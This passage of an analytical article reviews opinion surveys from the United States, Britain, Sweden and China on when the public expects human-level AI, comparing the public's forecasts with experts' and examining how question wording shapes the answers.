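| American public, 2018 (median answers for 2028, 2038 and 2068) | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 (group forecast for 2030, 2040 and 2070) | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The question format doesn't explain the difference. Everyone in the public survey answered in the fixed-years format, which tends to produce later dates, but only some of the researchers did.

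The remaining difference in wording is that the researchers compared machines with the median person *paid* to do each task, while the public compared them with the median human. The median human can't perform surgery or translate Czech, so a machine could beat that person at either task and still be much worse than a professional. Someone who took the public's definition literally could therefore defend an earlier date, though nobody has tested how many respondents read it that way. But the researchers' date hardly moved when the threshold dropped from every task to 90% of them, so this difference is unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 30 years.

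The public therefore probably did expect HLMI much sooner than researchers did, although the reasons first given for this conclusion were poor. It is less clear why. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Zhang suggested that the public might have a different idea of what AI is, or might not understand what goes into AI research. If a general lack of technical knowledge were the main cause, people with computing or engineering degrees should have been much closer to the researchers, but their average chance of HLMI by 2028 was 48%, while the researchers' forecast for 2030 was 5%.

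## How did American expectations change after ChatGPT, and where do they stand now?

Americans expected human-level machines soon even before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2018, the median respondent to GovAI's survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. ChatGPT may have made the public's expected dates even earlier.

There is surprisingly little evidence that American expectations of AGI changed after ChatGPT. The best before-and-after survey found that people expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, but it has no such comparison for AGI. In polls since then, Americans have rated today's AI a little more highly but have not become more likely to think that AI will overtake people. In spring 2026, they were slightly less likely to think so than a year earlier.

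Few pollsters have asked the same question for long enough to show much more than this. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes comparable long-run polling on AI as rare, because most surveys provide only a snapshot. Surveys that ask different questions can get different results even when opinion hasn't changed.

### The AIMS survey before and after ChatGPT

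For its AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute asked 1,232 US adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. It asked a new sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023, about six months after the release. In June and July 2023, it asked another 1,099 people 111 related questions.

In 2023, the median answers were two years until AGI (about 2025) and five years each until human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence (about 2028). The Sentience Institute did not define these terms, so the answers may reflect how people reacted to the names more than what they expected of any particular machine.

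The Institute reports a change since 2021 only for sentient AI, where expected timelines became significantly shorter on two questions. It gives no 2021 figure for AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. The two-year median for AGI comes from 2023 alone, so it can't be attributed to ChatGPT. Americans might have given much the same answer in 2021.

Sentience is also a different threshold from AGI. The Institute defines it as the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. A machine could do every job in the economy without feeling anything, and one that felt pain might not be very intelligent. Earlier expected dates for sentient AI are evidence that people expect AGI sooner only to the extent that they confuse the two. Some probably do, but nobody knows how many.

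The change in the sentience timeline may mainly reflect people's views of existing AI rather than their expectations for the future. In 2023, 20% of respondents thought that some AIs were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. The analysts count "already" as a wait of zero years, so people who come to believe that sentient AI exists can lower the median. Suppose five people expect it in 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, which gives a median of 10. If the person who said 30 decides that a chatbot already has feelings, the answers become 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the median falls to 5 even though the other four people haven't changed their minds.

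The switch in answer codes between the two surveys could also have exaggerated the change. In 2021, the most natural mistake was to type 0 for "zero years, it's here", which the analysts would have recorded as "never" and left out of the median. In 2023, it was to type 0 for "no, never", which they would have recorded as "already". Both mistakes would make the 2023 timeline look shorter compared with the 2021 one. Two questions moved in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but less if both used these codes.

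Comparing the AIMS figures with GovAI's from 2018 shows little sign that the expected calendar date moved. GovAI's analysts estimated from the public's answers that HLMI had a 50% chance of existing by 2026. Five years later, the AIMS medians were 2025 for AGI and 2028 for human-level AI. The definitions and methods differ far too much for a precise comparison, and the AIMS medians exclude people who said "never". Still, the expected wait had shortened largely because five years had passed.

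### Will AI overtake people, or has it already?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how likely AI is to eventually become more intelligent than people. Respondents can also answer that it already is. All four polls in the table took place after ChatGPT's release.

| Poll | Respondents | "It already is" | Very or somewhat likely | Unlikely or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 6% (probable reading) | 57% (probable reading) | 38% (probable reading) |
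| March 2024 | 1,073 | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 10% | 44% | 46% |

The shares in the first row, from YouGov (2023), are 27%, 30%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 15%, but it isn't certain which answer each belongs to. The most plausible order is "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely", "not likely at all", "it already is" and "not sure". YouGov put "it already is" first in later polls, but that order is hard to believe here because it would mean that 27% of Americans thought in April 2023 that AI had already overtaken them, and that half of that group changed their minds within a year.

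On the plausible reading, the share answering "it already is" rose from 6% to 14% between April 2023 and March 2024, while the share answering "likely" fell by 13 points. Some people seem to have gone from expecting AI to overtake people to thinking it already had, in the first full year when anyone could try a capable chatbot. The combined share for the two answers fell slightly, from 63% to 58%. The samples differed a little, though, since the 2023 poll covered US adults and the three later ones covered adult citizens.

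The later polls are easier to compare. YouGov found in March 2024 that 58% of Americans thought AI had overtaken people or was likely to. The share was 60% in March 2025 and 54% in YouGov's *AI* (2026). Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is about 5.5 points, just under the latest fall of 6 points. Between the last two polls, the share who thought it "not likely at all" that AI would overtake people rose from 9% to 14%, while the "very likely" share fell from 25% to 20%.

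Public opinion on how intelligent AI will eventually become was flat for two years and then became slightly more sceptical, while the technology was improving quickly. The evidence doesn't suggest that the public has steadily come to expect AGI.

Answers seem to depend on whether the question says "AI". A few weeks before the 2026 poll, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 people nearly the same question about "a technology" instead of AI. Of these, 19% said it already was more intelligent than people, almost twice the share for AI, and 46% thought it likely. Anyone who thinks AI is more intelligent than people must also think that a technology is, so the extra people presumably had something else in mind. They were most likely thinking of ordinary computers, which have been better than people at arithmetic for decades.

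YouGov has also reported that twice as many Americans now rate computers as more intelligent than people as did in 2022. This is probably the best sign that more people believe the threshold has already been passed. We can't tell from this how common the belief is, because a doubling could mean a rise from 8% to 16% or from 30% to 60%. The doubling is also hard to reconcile with the AI question, on which the share answering "it already is" has drifted down since March 2024. Either most of the doubling happened before then, or people have become more impressed with computers in general than with what they call AI.

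The closest thing to a repeated measure of the expected date comes from the polling company Public First, which found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

### AI now and in ten years

YouGov's questions about particular jobs are closer to a forecast, because they include a date. In August 2025 and spring 2026, the company asked Americans how AI compares with people who do various tasks professionally, and how it would compare a decade later. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals. It covers the ten tasks for which both polls asked both questions.

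| Task | Better now (August 2025) | Better now (spring 2026) | Better in ten years (August 2025) | Better in ten years (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 47% | 57% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 34% | 44% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| Diagnosing illness | 20% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 22% | 28% | 24% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 20% | 27% | 24% |
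| Customer service | 15% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 14% | 23% | 22% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Average | 20.8% | 22.7% | 30.5% | 26.4% |

Between August 2025 and spring 2026, ratings of present AI rose slightly on seven of the ten tasks in the table, while expectations for a decade ahead fell. Across the 22 tasks included in both polls' ten-year questions, the share of respondents expecting AI to be better fell on 20 and stayed the same on two. The average for the ten tasks in the table was 9.7 points higher for the future than for the present in August 2025, but only 3.7 points higher by spring 2026.

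In the oddest case, translation, 47% of respondents to the 2026 poll thought AI was already better than professionals, but only 45% thought it would be in ten years. Probably few people expect AI to get worse at translation. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error, and more people were unsure about the future than about the present. The two percentages also come from partly different people, because YouGov gave each respondent a random 15 of the 22 tasks.

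The order of the questions may explain more. YouGov's published results for August 2025 list the ten-year question first, while those for 2026 start with the question about the present. If YouGov asked the questions in that order, the 2026 respondents rated today's AI just before the question about the future, and some may have repeated their answer. The fall in expectations could therefore be partly or even largely an artefact. Still, the two polls fairly safely rule out a large rise.

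In the newer poll, 14% of Americans expect AI to be better than professionals at running a business by 2036, 13% at judging court cases, and 21% at surgery. Including those who answered "about equal" raises the figure for running a business to only 33%. Most Americans don't seem to expect a machine within ten years that can match professionals at the full range of human work, which is what most researchers mean by AGI or HLMI.

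That is very hard to reconcile with the two-year median from 2023, unless the AIMS respondents had something much more modest in mind. A person might well think that a chatbot able to discuss anything has "general intelligence" but would make a terrible judge.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a longer period and finds the same small improvement in how people rate current AI. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. In all three areas, more people came to think AI did about as well as a person, while the share who thought it did better hardly changed. Ratings of AI's hiring recommendations also barely changed. The share who thought AI did better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

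Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. Three years of new models had shifted opinion by a few points, from "worse" towards "about the same".

### AI compared with people in 2026

Pollsters have recently begun asking about AI's general thinking ability. Their results vary so much that it's hard to give a single figure for how many Americans believe it already matches humans'.

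In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) asked how AI's thinking and reasoning abilities compared with those of humans. Among respondents, 43% said AI's were worse, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. Younger adults rated AI more highly, with 48% of those under 45 saying it was equal or better and 38% saying it was worse, compared with 31% and 47% of older adults.

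Seven weeks later, in July, YouGov asked whether AI could think better or worse than the average person, and 33% answered better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The share of Americans who considered AI the better thinker seems to have almost doubled in two months.

It almost certainly hadn't. The word "humans" may make people think of everything humans can do, including Einstein's work, and "the average person" is a lower standard. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the July poll also compared AI with humans on questions that require complex reasoning, and 33% thought AI was better there too, against 28% who thought it was worse. The rest of the July questionnaire may also have affected the answers, since it asked people to rank AI against toddlers, professors, presidents and celebrities.

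Those rankings suggest that many respondents weren't placing AI at any particular level of ability. The net figures below are the share who thought AI was better at thinking minus the share who thought it was worse.

| AI compared with | Net share who think AI is better |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average elementary school student | +40 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
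| Republicans | +15 |
| Democrats | +13 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average computer programmer | +2 |
| The average college professor | +1 |

The comparisons with children come out in a sensible order, unlike those with adults. If respondents had a definite idea of how well AI thinks, they should put it much further ahead of the average person than of a professor, but the two figures are only three points apart. It is also hard to see how AI could be well ahead of Democrats, further ahead of Republicans, and about level with the average person. YouGov points out that Democrats and Republicans each take a low view of the other side. By the same logic, the 52% who thought AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and the 51% who thought so of Joe Biden were largely expressing a view of the two presidents.

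YouGov also asked respondents to compare themselves with AI, and more said AI was better at thinking than said it was worse. Of the 14 individuals in the poll, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom respondents, on balance, rated above AI.

The answers also depended on the kind of thinking. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than humans and 18% thought it was worse. For creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse. Someone could therefore judge the same AI to be more or less intelligent than people, depending on which ability they had in mind.

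Between April and July 2026, the share of Americans who believed that AI was ahead of people varied with the question asked. Ten percent said AI was already "more intelligent than people", 17 percent said it was better than humans at reasoning, and 33 percent said it was better than the average person at thinking. Including those who answered "about the same", which would be enough for human-level AI, raises the last two figures to 38 percent and 58 percent.

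Sentient AI was the only threshold for which AIMS found a change after ChatGPT, and newer polling suggests that few Americans think it already exists. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 7% thought that some AI systems had already developed consciousness, 33% thought that some would, and another 33% thought that they wouldn't. In 2023, 20% of AIMS respondents thought some AIs were already sentient, but this doesn't prove that belief has fallen, because people may understand "consciousness" and "sentience" differently.

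### Worry has grown faster than belief

Americans have become more worried about AI but no more convinced that it will become smarter than people. In YouGov polls, the share very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race was 39% in 2024, 37% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 polls, the share who thought AI was already smarter than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54%.

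The two trends are compatible. AI that is less intelligent than people could still help someone build a weapon, and a person who thinks disaster is unlikely may worry more after hearing about it more often. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed Americans about advanced AI, half thought it very likely to cause significant harm if developers didn't build in proper safeguards. Someone who expects such systems in 2090 can share that view, because it is about what happens if they arrive.

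As worry about AI has grown, so has the expectation that it will leave fewer jobs. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. People can expect job losses without expecting AGI, because an employer can replace a translator with software that is somewhat worse but much cheaper. Growing alarm about jobs is therefore not evidence that the public expects AGI sooner, and neither is the finding in YouGov's May–June poll that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

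### Was it ChatGPT?

Even the change that AIMS did find is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because one reading before the release and one after are not enough to distinguish a sudden shift in late 2022 from a gradual one that began years earlier.

Part of the drop would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because AIMS asks how many years away a kind of AI is, and about a year and a half passed between the two surveys. Someone who expected sentient AI in 2030 both times would have answered about eight and a half years in late 2021 and seven in mid-2023. Only a drop of more than about a year and a half would mean that people had come to expect an earlier date.

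Events other than ChatGPT could have changed expectations. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly argued that the company's language model LaMDA was self-aware. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out the same year, and the Sentience Institute names both alongside ChatGPT as reasons 2022 was a major year for AI. By the time the second survey began, OpenAI had also released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models. The timeline for sentient AI is the only one known to have shortened, and it is also the one Lemoine's claim is most likely to have affected, because the claim was specifically about sentience.

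The evidence that expectations shifted after ChatGPT is much stronger for AI researchers. Their 50% date for HLMI showed no visible trend before ChatGPT, at 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but moved to 2047 within about a year. No equivalent baseline exists for the public. The closest are GovAI's 2017 pilot and 2018 main survey, in which the median estimated chance of human-level machines within ten years rose from 44% to 54%. The two surveys used different definitions and recruited respondents differently, so the rise may not mean that expectations were increasing well before ChatGPT.

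The twice-yearly question in YouGov's *Robot intelligence* tracker is better suited to this comparison. Our World in Data lists four waves before ChatGPT, from January 2021 to June 2022, and seven after it, from January 2023 to December 2025. The four earlier waves are enough to show whether opinion was already changing. The phrase "most robots" is again a problem, because a person whose view of AI changed completely after using a chatbot could still give the same answer as before.

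Americans' awareness of AI grew over about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which is another reason not to expect a clean break in any series. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 26% had heard or read a lot about AI in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the release, while 15% had heard nothing at all. The share who had heard a lot rose to 33% by August 2023, 40% a year later and 47% in June 2025, then levelled off at 48% in February 2026. If ChatGPT changed what people expected, the change was probably just as gradual, and would be very hard to distinguish from a trend already under way.

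## What do people in Britain, Sweden and other countries expect?

In 2024, 47% of British adults told the polling company Public First that AI would be as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s. In the same year, 72% of the Swedes who answered a university survey said that AI would never be able to do all types of jobs as well as people. The two questions were very different, which may explain some of the contrast. Few polls outside the United States include a question about when human-level AI will arrive, and fewer use the same wording in more than one country. The best exception is from Public First, which asked the same question in Britain and the United States.

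### Britain and the United States

Public First surveyed 2,003 British adults online from 8 to 14 March 2023, and 2,052 American adults from 8 to 19 March. It weighted both samples by age, gender, region and social grade. It polled both countries again in 2024. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a press release from an American think tank, reports a British sample of over 2,000 for that year.

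Respondents chose the decade in which someone was likely to first develop an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", that is as smart as a human. They could also answer that this had already happened.

| | Britain, 2023 | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 56% | 47% | 55% |
| It already exists | 21% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
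| Still to come, but by the end of the 2030s | 28% | 28% | 27% | 27% |

The subtraction in the last row assumes that the totals in the first row include people who think human-level AI already exists. Dupont and colleagues don't state this, but the alternative is hard to believe. If the American total for 2024 left those people out, 83% of Americans would think that human-level AI either already existed or would exist by 2039, leaving only 17% for all later dates, "never" and "don't know" combined.

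On this reading, Americans were no more likely than Britons to expect human-level AI to arrive between the poll and 2039. They were more likely to think that it was already here, which accounts for the whole gap between the countries in both years. But in 2024, among people who didn't think human-level AI existed yet, 38% of Americans and 34% of Britons expected it by the end of the 2030s, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

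Dupont and colleagues give two versions of the American result for 2023. In their summary, 28% of Americans think human-level AI already exists and the typical respondent expects it in 2023–2029. In the main text, the figures are 21% and 2030–2039. The main text repeats a passage from the British report word for word, including the figures, so somebody probably copied it and forgot to update it. The 28% in the summary also matches the American result from 2024.

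If the summary is right, the median American answer in 2023 was 2023–2029 and the median British answer was 2030–2039. The shares expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s were only seven points apart, but that was enough to put the medians in different decades, which can make the difference look like a decade or more.

The British median also can't cover everyone in the poll, because a median in the 2030s requires at least half of respondents to choose that decade or an earlier answer, and only 49% did. Public First presumably left out people who answered "don't know", and may have left out those who answered "never" as well. The claim that the average Briton expects AGI in the 2030s therefore applies only to Britons who gave an opinion.

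Still, the gap between the two countries is probably real. With about 2,000 people in each sample, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three or four points, and the gap was seven or eight points in both years. The year-to-year changes of one or two points are well within the margin of error. Answers about jobs differ in the same direction. In 2023, 45% of American workers and 40% of British workers thought that an AI could do their job better than them within a decade. In 2024, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely AI was to be able to do their job as well as them within 20 years, and the averages were 4.7 in the United States and 4.3 in Britain.

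Answers differ more by age within Britain than they do between the countries. On the same scale, Dupont and colleagues found an average of 5.2 among Britons aged 18 to 24 and 3.0 among those aged 65 or over, a gap more than five times the one between the countries. The question may have meant less to the older group, because many of them have no job for AI to take over.

Britons and Americans may also disagree slightly about what counts as being as smart as a human. In 2024, half of Britons thought an AI would have to be able to feel emotions to count, compared with "over 40%" of Americans. Someone who requires emotions has good reason to exclude a chatbot, however well it reasons. Part of the gap in who thinks human-level AI already exists could therefore come from how people in each country understand "smart", rather than how capable they think AI is.

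In the 2023 polls, only 13% of Britons and 12% of Americans thought an AI could never be as smart as a human.

Public First also asked in 2024 when an AI would be at least ten times as intelligent as humans. Among Britons, 39% expected this by the end of the 2040s, only eight points fewer than the share who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "ten times as intelligent" meant, which isn't obvious.

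Dupont and colleagues report that just over 21% of respondents in a 2025 American poll expected AGI before the end of the decade. This is lower than the 28% who had said a year earlier that human-level AI already existed. The newer figure probably leaves out people who think AGI is already here, though that belief may instead have fallen sharply. It would be a mistake to treat the two numbers as a trend. There doesn't seem to be a British counterpart to the 2025 figure.

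### Sweden

The Swedish survey has the best sample of any study in this section. Fors Connolly and colleagues, sociologists at Umeå University, surveyed a random sample between 24 June and 21 October 2024. They first asked people to respond online, sent several reminders, and then posted a paper questionnaire to those who hadn't replied. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 (25.4%) took part.

The questionnaire asked whether and when AI would lead to six outcomes. Medical breakthroughs were by far the most widely expected, at 83%. About 41% expected a very large increase in unemployment, 40% a very large improvement in living standards, 39% a very large deterioration of democracy, and 34% superintelligent machines that humans couldn't control.

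The outcome closest to AGI, "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans", was the least expected. Only 28% thought AI development would lead to it.

| When AI will do all types of jobs as well as humans | Share of all 938 answers | Running total | Running total among believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In less than 1 year | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% | 4.8% | 17% |
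| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 13.1% | 46% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% | 19.8% | 70% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 22.9% | 81% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Never | 71.6% | 99.9% | |

Since 71.6% said "never", the median answer is "never", and by a wide margin.

The conditional median, which covers only the believers, is much earlier. Believers make up 28.3% of the answers, so their median falls where the running total reaches half of that, or 14.15%. The total is 13.1% after ten years and 19.8% after fifteen, which puts the median in the 11–15 year band. If answers were spread evenly within that band, the median would be about 11 years, or 2035.

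Only about 266 people were believers, so even the band that contains the median is uncertain. Of these believers, 46% expected such machines within ten years, with a margin of error of about six points. If the true share were just over half, the median would fall in the 6–10 year band instead.

Fors Connolly and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years, which doesn't fit these results. Only 5.4% of respondents, or 19% of the believers, chose "more than 20 years". The most common answer among believers was 6–10 years. Although 77% of respondents don't expect such machines within 20 years, that figure includes those who answered "never", which the team distinguishes from "late" elsewhere in the paper. The table is therefore a better source to quote than the abstract.

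(A smaller slip is in the discussion section, where the team puts the share expecting AGI within ten years at 12%. The table gives 13.1%. The lower figure probably leaves out the 0.7% who answered "less than 1 year".)

The "beyond 20 years" description fits uncontrollable superintelligence somewhat better. About a third of believers chose "more than 20 years", their most common answer, but the median believer expected uncontrollable superintelligence in about 15 years.

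The large majority for "never" could reflect who chose to reply. Three quarters of the people invited didn't, and Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or knowledgeable about it. But only a very large bias would change the median. For half of all those invited to expect AGI at some point, about 57% of the people who didn't reply would have to expect it, twice the share among those who did.

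The form of the question is a more serious worry. It offered only "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no "don't know" option. People with no opinion could skip it, and 88 of the 1,026 participants are missing from the results for this item. Others with no opinion probably picked the answer that felt safer, which for a claim as sweeping as "all types of jobs" is likely to be "will not". The analysts then recorded every "will not" as "never". The 71.6% surely includes some people who are convinced that no machine will ever do everything people do, but it may also include people who only thought this unlikely.

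The word "all" also makes the question demanding. A respondent could expect AI to replace accountants, drivers and most doctors and still answer "will not" because they doubt it will replace midwives or priests. This probably explains why more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that can do every job (28%). A respondent may have pictured superintelligence as a dangerous machine that outwits people but can't do physical jobs such as cutting hair. Fors Connolly and colleagues also suspect that the wording affected the answers, since AI researchers gave a far later date for automating every occupation than for machines doing every task.

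Swedes weren't dismissing AI in general. The team ran a latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, on the other five items. It produced three groups:

- **Optimists (47%)** nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and most expected better living standards. Only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- **Ambivalents (42%)** mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but about 70% also expected mass unemployment, and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
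- **Sceptics (11%)** expected little from AI, good or bad.

Only 11% of the sample were sceptics, so most of the people who answered "never" about machines doing every job must have expected AI to change something important. Across the groups, Swedes who expected the most powerful AI tended to be the worried ones.

Among the believers, neither education nor gender was significantly related to the dates they gave for any of the six developments. Older people tended to give earlier dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, but the correlation was weak (−0.19). A person's answers to different questions were much more closely related. The correlation between the dates for machines that can do every job and for uncontrollable superintelligence was 0.70, and people who expected either soon also tended to expect mass unemployment soon. Respondents may have had a consistent picture of the future,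 or they may just have had a general feeling that AI was moving quickly or slowly and applied it to each question.

### China

Two Chinese surveys asked about human-level or smarter AI, but neither had a sample that could represent the country.

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports an online survey of 1,032 people from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT. The team posted the link publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat. More than half of the respondents worked in AI or another natural science. "Strong AI" covered both AI that can do every task humans can and superintelligence, so respondents could have meant either.

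More than three quarters of participants thought strong AI was achievable. The date participants chose most often was 2050, followed by "after 2120". People in AI and other natural sciences were more likely than humanities scholars and people in other professions to say that strong AI would never arrive. People with technical training also had more doubts in GovAI's American survey.

In this survey, 89% of participants gave a date for strong AI, a total Zeng and Sun reached by adding up the shares for every date on the list, from the earliest to "after 2120". The other 11% presumably answered "never" or left the question blank. Reports of the survey often misread the total and say that around 90% of participants expected strong AI only after 2120, as Corvino and Li (2024) do in *Survey*.

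Zeng and Sun compare their 89% with Walsh's 2109, the median year by which AI experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 90% chance, and suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than experts elsewhere. The comparison can't show who expected AI later, because the share of people who choose a date is different from the probability that one person assigns to it.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Up to a quarter of participants thought that strong AI wasn't achievable, but only 11% said that it would never arrive. Some of those who thought it unachievable explained that current technology couldn't achieve it, so they could still have expected it in the next century.

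In April 2024, Corvino and Li ran their own survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant a small sum. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, with no date specified, while 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking students and were less likely to agree.

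Corvino and Li compare the 50% with an estimate by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that 67% of American adults thought this at least moderately likely. The answer options may explain much of the gap. A student who thought the chance was about even could reasonably have chosen "neutral", while an American with the same view could have chosen "moderately likely". Corvino and Li also point out that students at two elite universities aren't representative of the Chinese public.

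### Countries without a dated forecast

There are no readily available national polls from Germany, the Netherlands, France, Australia, Japan or India that ask the public when human-level AI will arrive, though some may exist in local languages. Pollsters in these countries have asked many other questions about AI.

The closest survey question to one about when AGI will arrive comes from Germany. In autumn 2023 Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, asked 1,004 people aged 16 or over by telephone when AI would noticeably change society. The answers give a date, but AI that is nowhere near human level can also change society noticeably. Someone who thinks that chatbots have already changed schools could answer "now" and still expect AGI never to arrive.

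International surveys are large enough to compare many countries, but they mainly cover subjects other than when people expect AGI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, and one of its themes was whom people trust to regulate AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* compared attitudes in nine countries, including Australia, France and Germany. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several such surveys from more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asians as the most optimistic and North Americans and Europeans as more sceptical.

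Optimism about AI's effects is a poor guide to when people expect it to match humans. The Swedish optimists were much less likely than the ambivalent respondents to expect superintelligence.

### How much of the difference is national?

In Sweden, 20% of people expected that by 2039, 15 years after the survey, machines would be able to do every job. In Britain, 47% expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, a raw gap of 27 points.

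Twenty points of the British figure come from people who think that human-level AI already exists. Swedes couldn't choose "already", and only 0.7% chose the nearest option, "less than 1 year". Swedes may be less impressed by today's AI, but it is also much easier to believe that a chatbot is as smart as a person than that it can already do every job, including manual ones. Another 27% of Britons expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, seven points above the Swedish figure. Among only those Britons who think it is still to come, the share is 34%, 14 points above the Swedish figure.

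The remaining gap could easily come from other differences between the surveys. "All types of jobs" is a harder test than "as smart as a human", and the Swedish question made people decide whether it would happen at all before considering a date. The sample may also matter, because the Swedish team reached some people by post who would never join an online panel and who may well have been less familiar with AI. But nobody has published the Swedish web and paper answers separately, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

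Different wordings have also produced conflicting answers within the United States, so most of the apparent difference between Sweden and Britain is probably due to the questions. Swedes may be somewhat more doubtful about human-level AI than Britons, but these two surveys can't establish that. The difference between Britain and the United States is better supported because the wording was the same. It was small, about eight points in 2024, and nearly all of it came from Americans who think human-level AI has already arrived.

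## Do the public and experts disagree when they answer the same questions?

Yes, but the direction of the disagreement seems to have reversed. In 2018, the American public expected high-level machine intelligence decades before AI researchers did. Since June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked both groups identical questions, and on most of them the public expects slower progress than the experts. The evidence for this reversal is good for particular milestones, such as software tasks and maths scores, but much weaker for AGI itself.

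### LEAP's experts and its public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three of the panel's monthly surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave included 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Participants also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

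Murphy and colleagues invited experts whom a government might consult, choosing them by citations, conference papers or employer. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who work on AI risk, were overrepresented among those who replied, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. The team weighted the answers to correct for both differences, which barely changed the results.

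The public respondents came from a narrower pool. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended at high school, and weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party. The weighted group resembles American adults on those traits, but its members are probably more willing than most to spend half an hour on forecasts for $8.

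Most panellists take the task seriously. They see background information and past figures for each question, give a forecast and explain it in writing. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for stating what they believe. Under one such rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say so, but 0.25 if they say 10%. Prizes give people little incentive to be accurate about 2050, because nobody will be able to score those forecasts for decades.

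### Where the public expects less

The first three waves ran in the second half of 2025. The table gives median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives averages.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath in 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
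| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI in 2030 | About 30% | About 21% |
| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press by 2040 | 32% | 22% |

(FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a maths PhD student several days.)

Among forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress, the public's median answer implied slower progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and faster progress in 21%. The difference was not statistically significant in the rest.

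The public still expects a lot of change. The survey gave panellists a current figure of 2% for AI's share of work hours, so the public's forecast of 10% would be a fivefold increase in about five years. That forecast is also within the range of expert opinion, since a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more.

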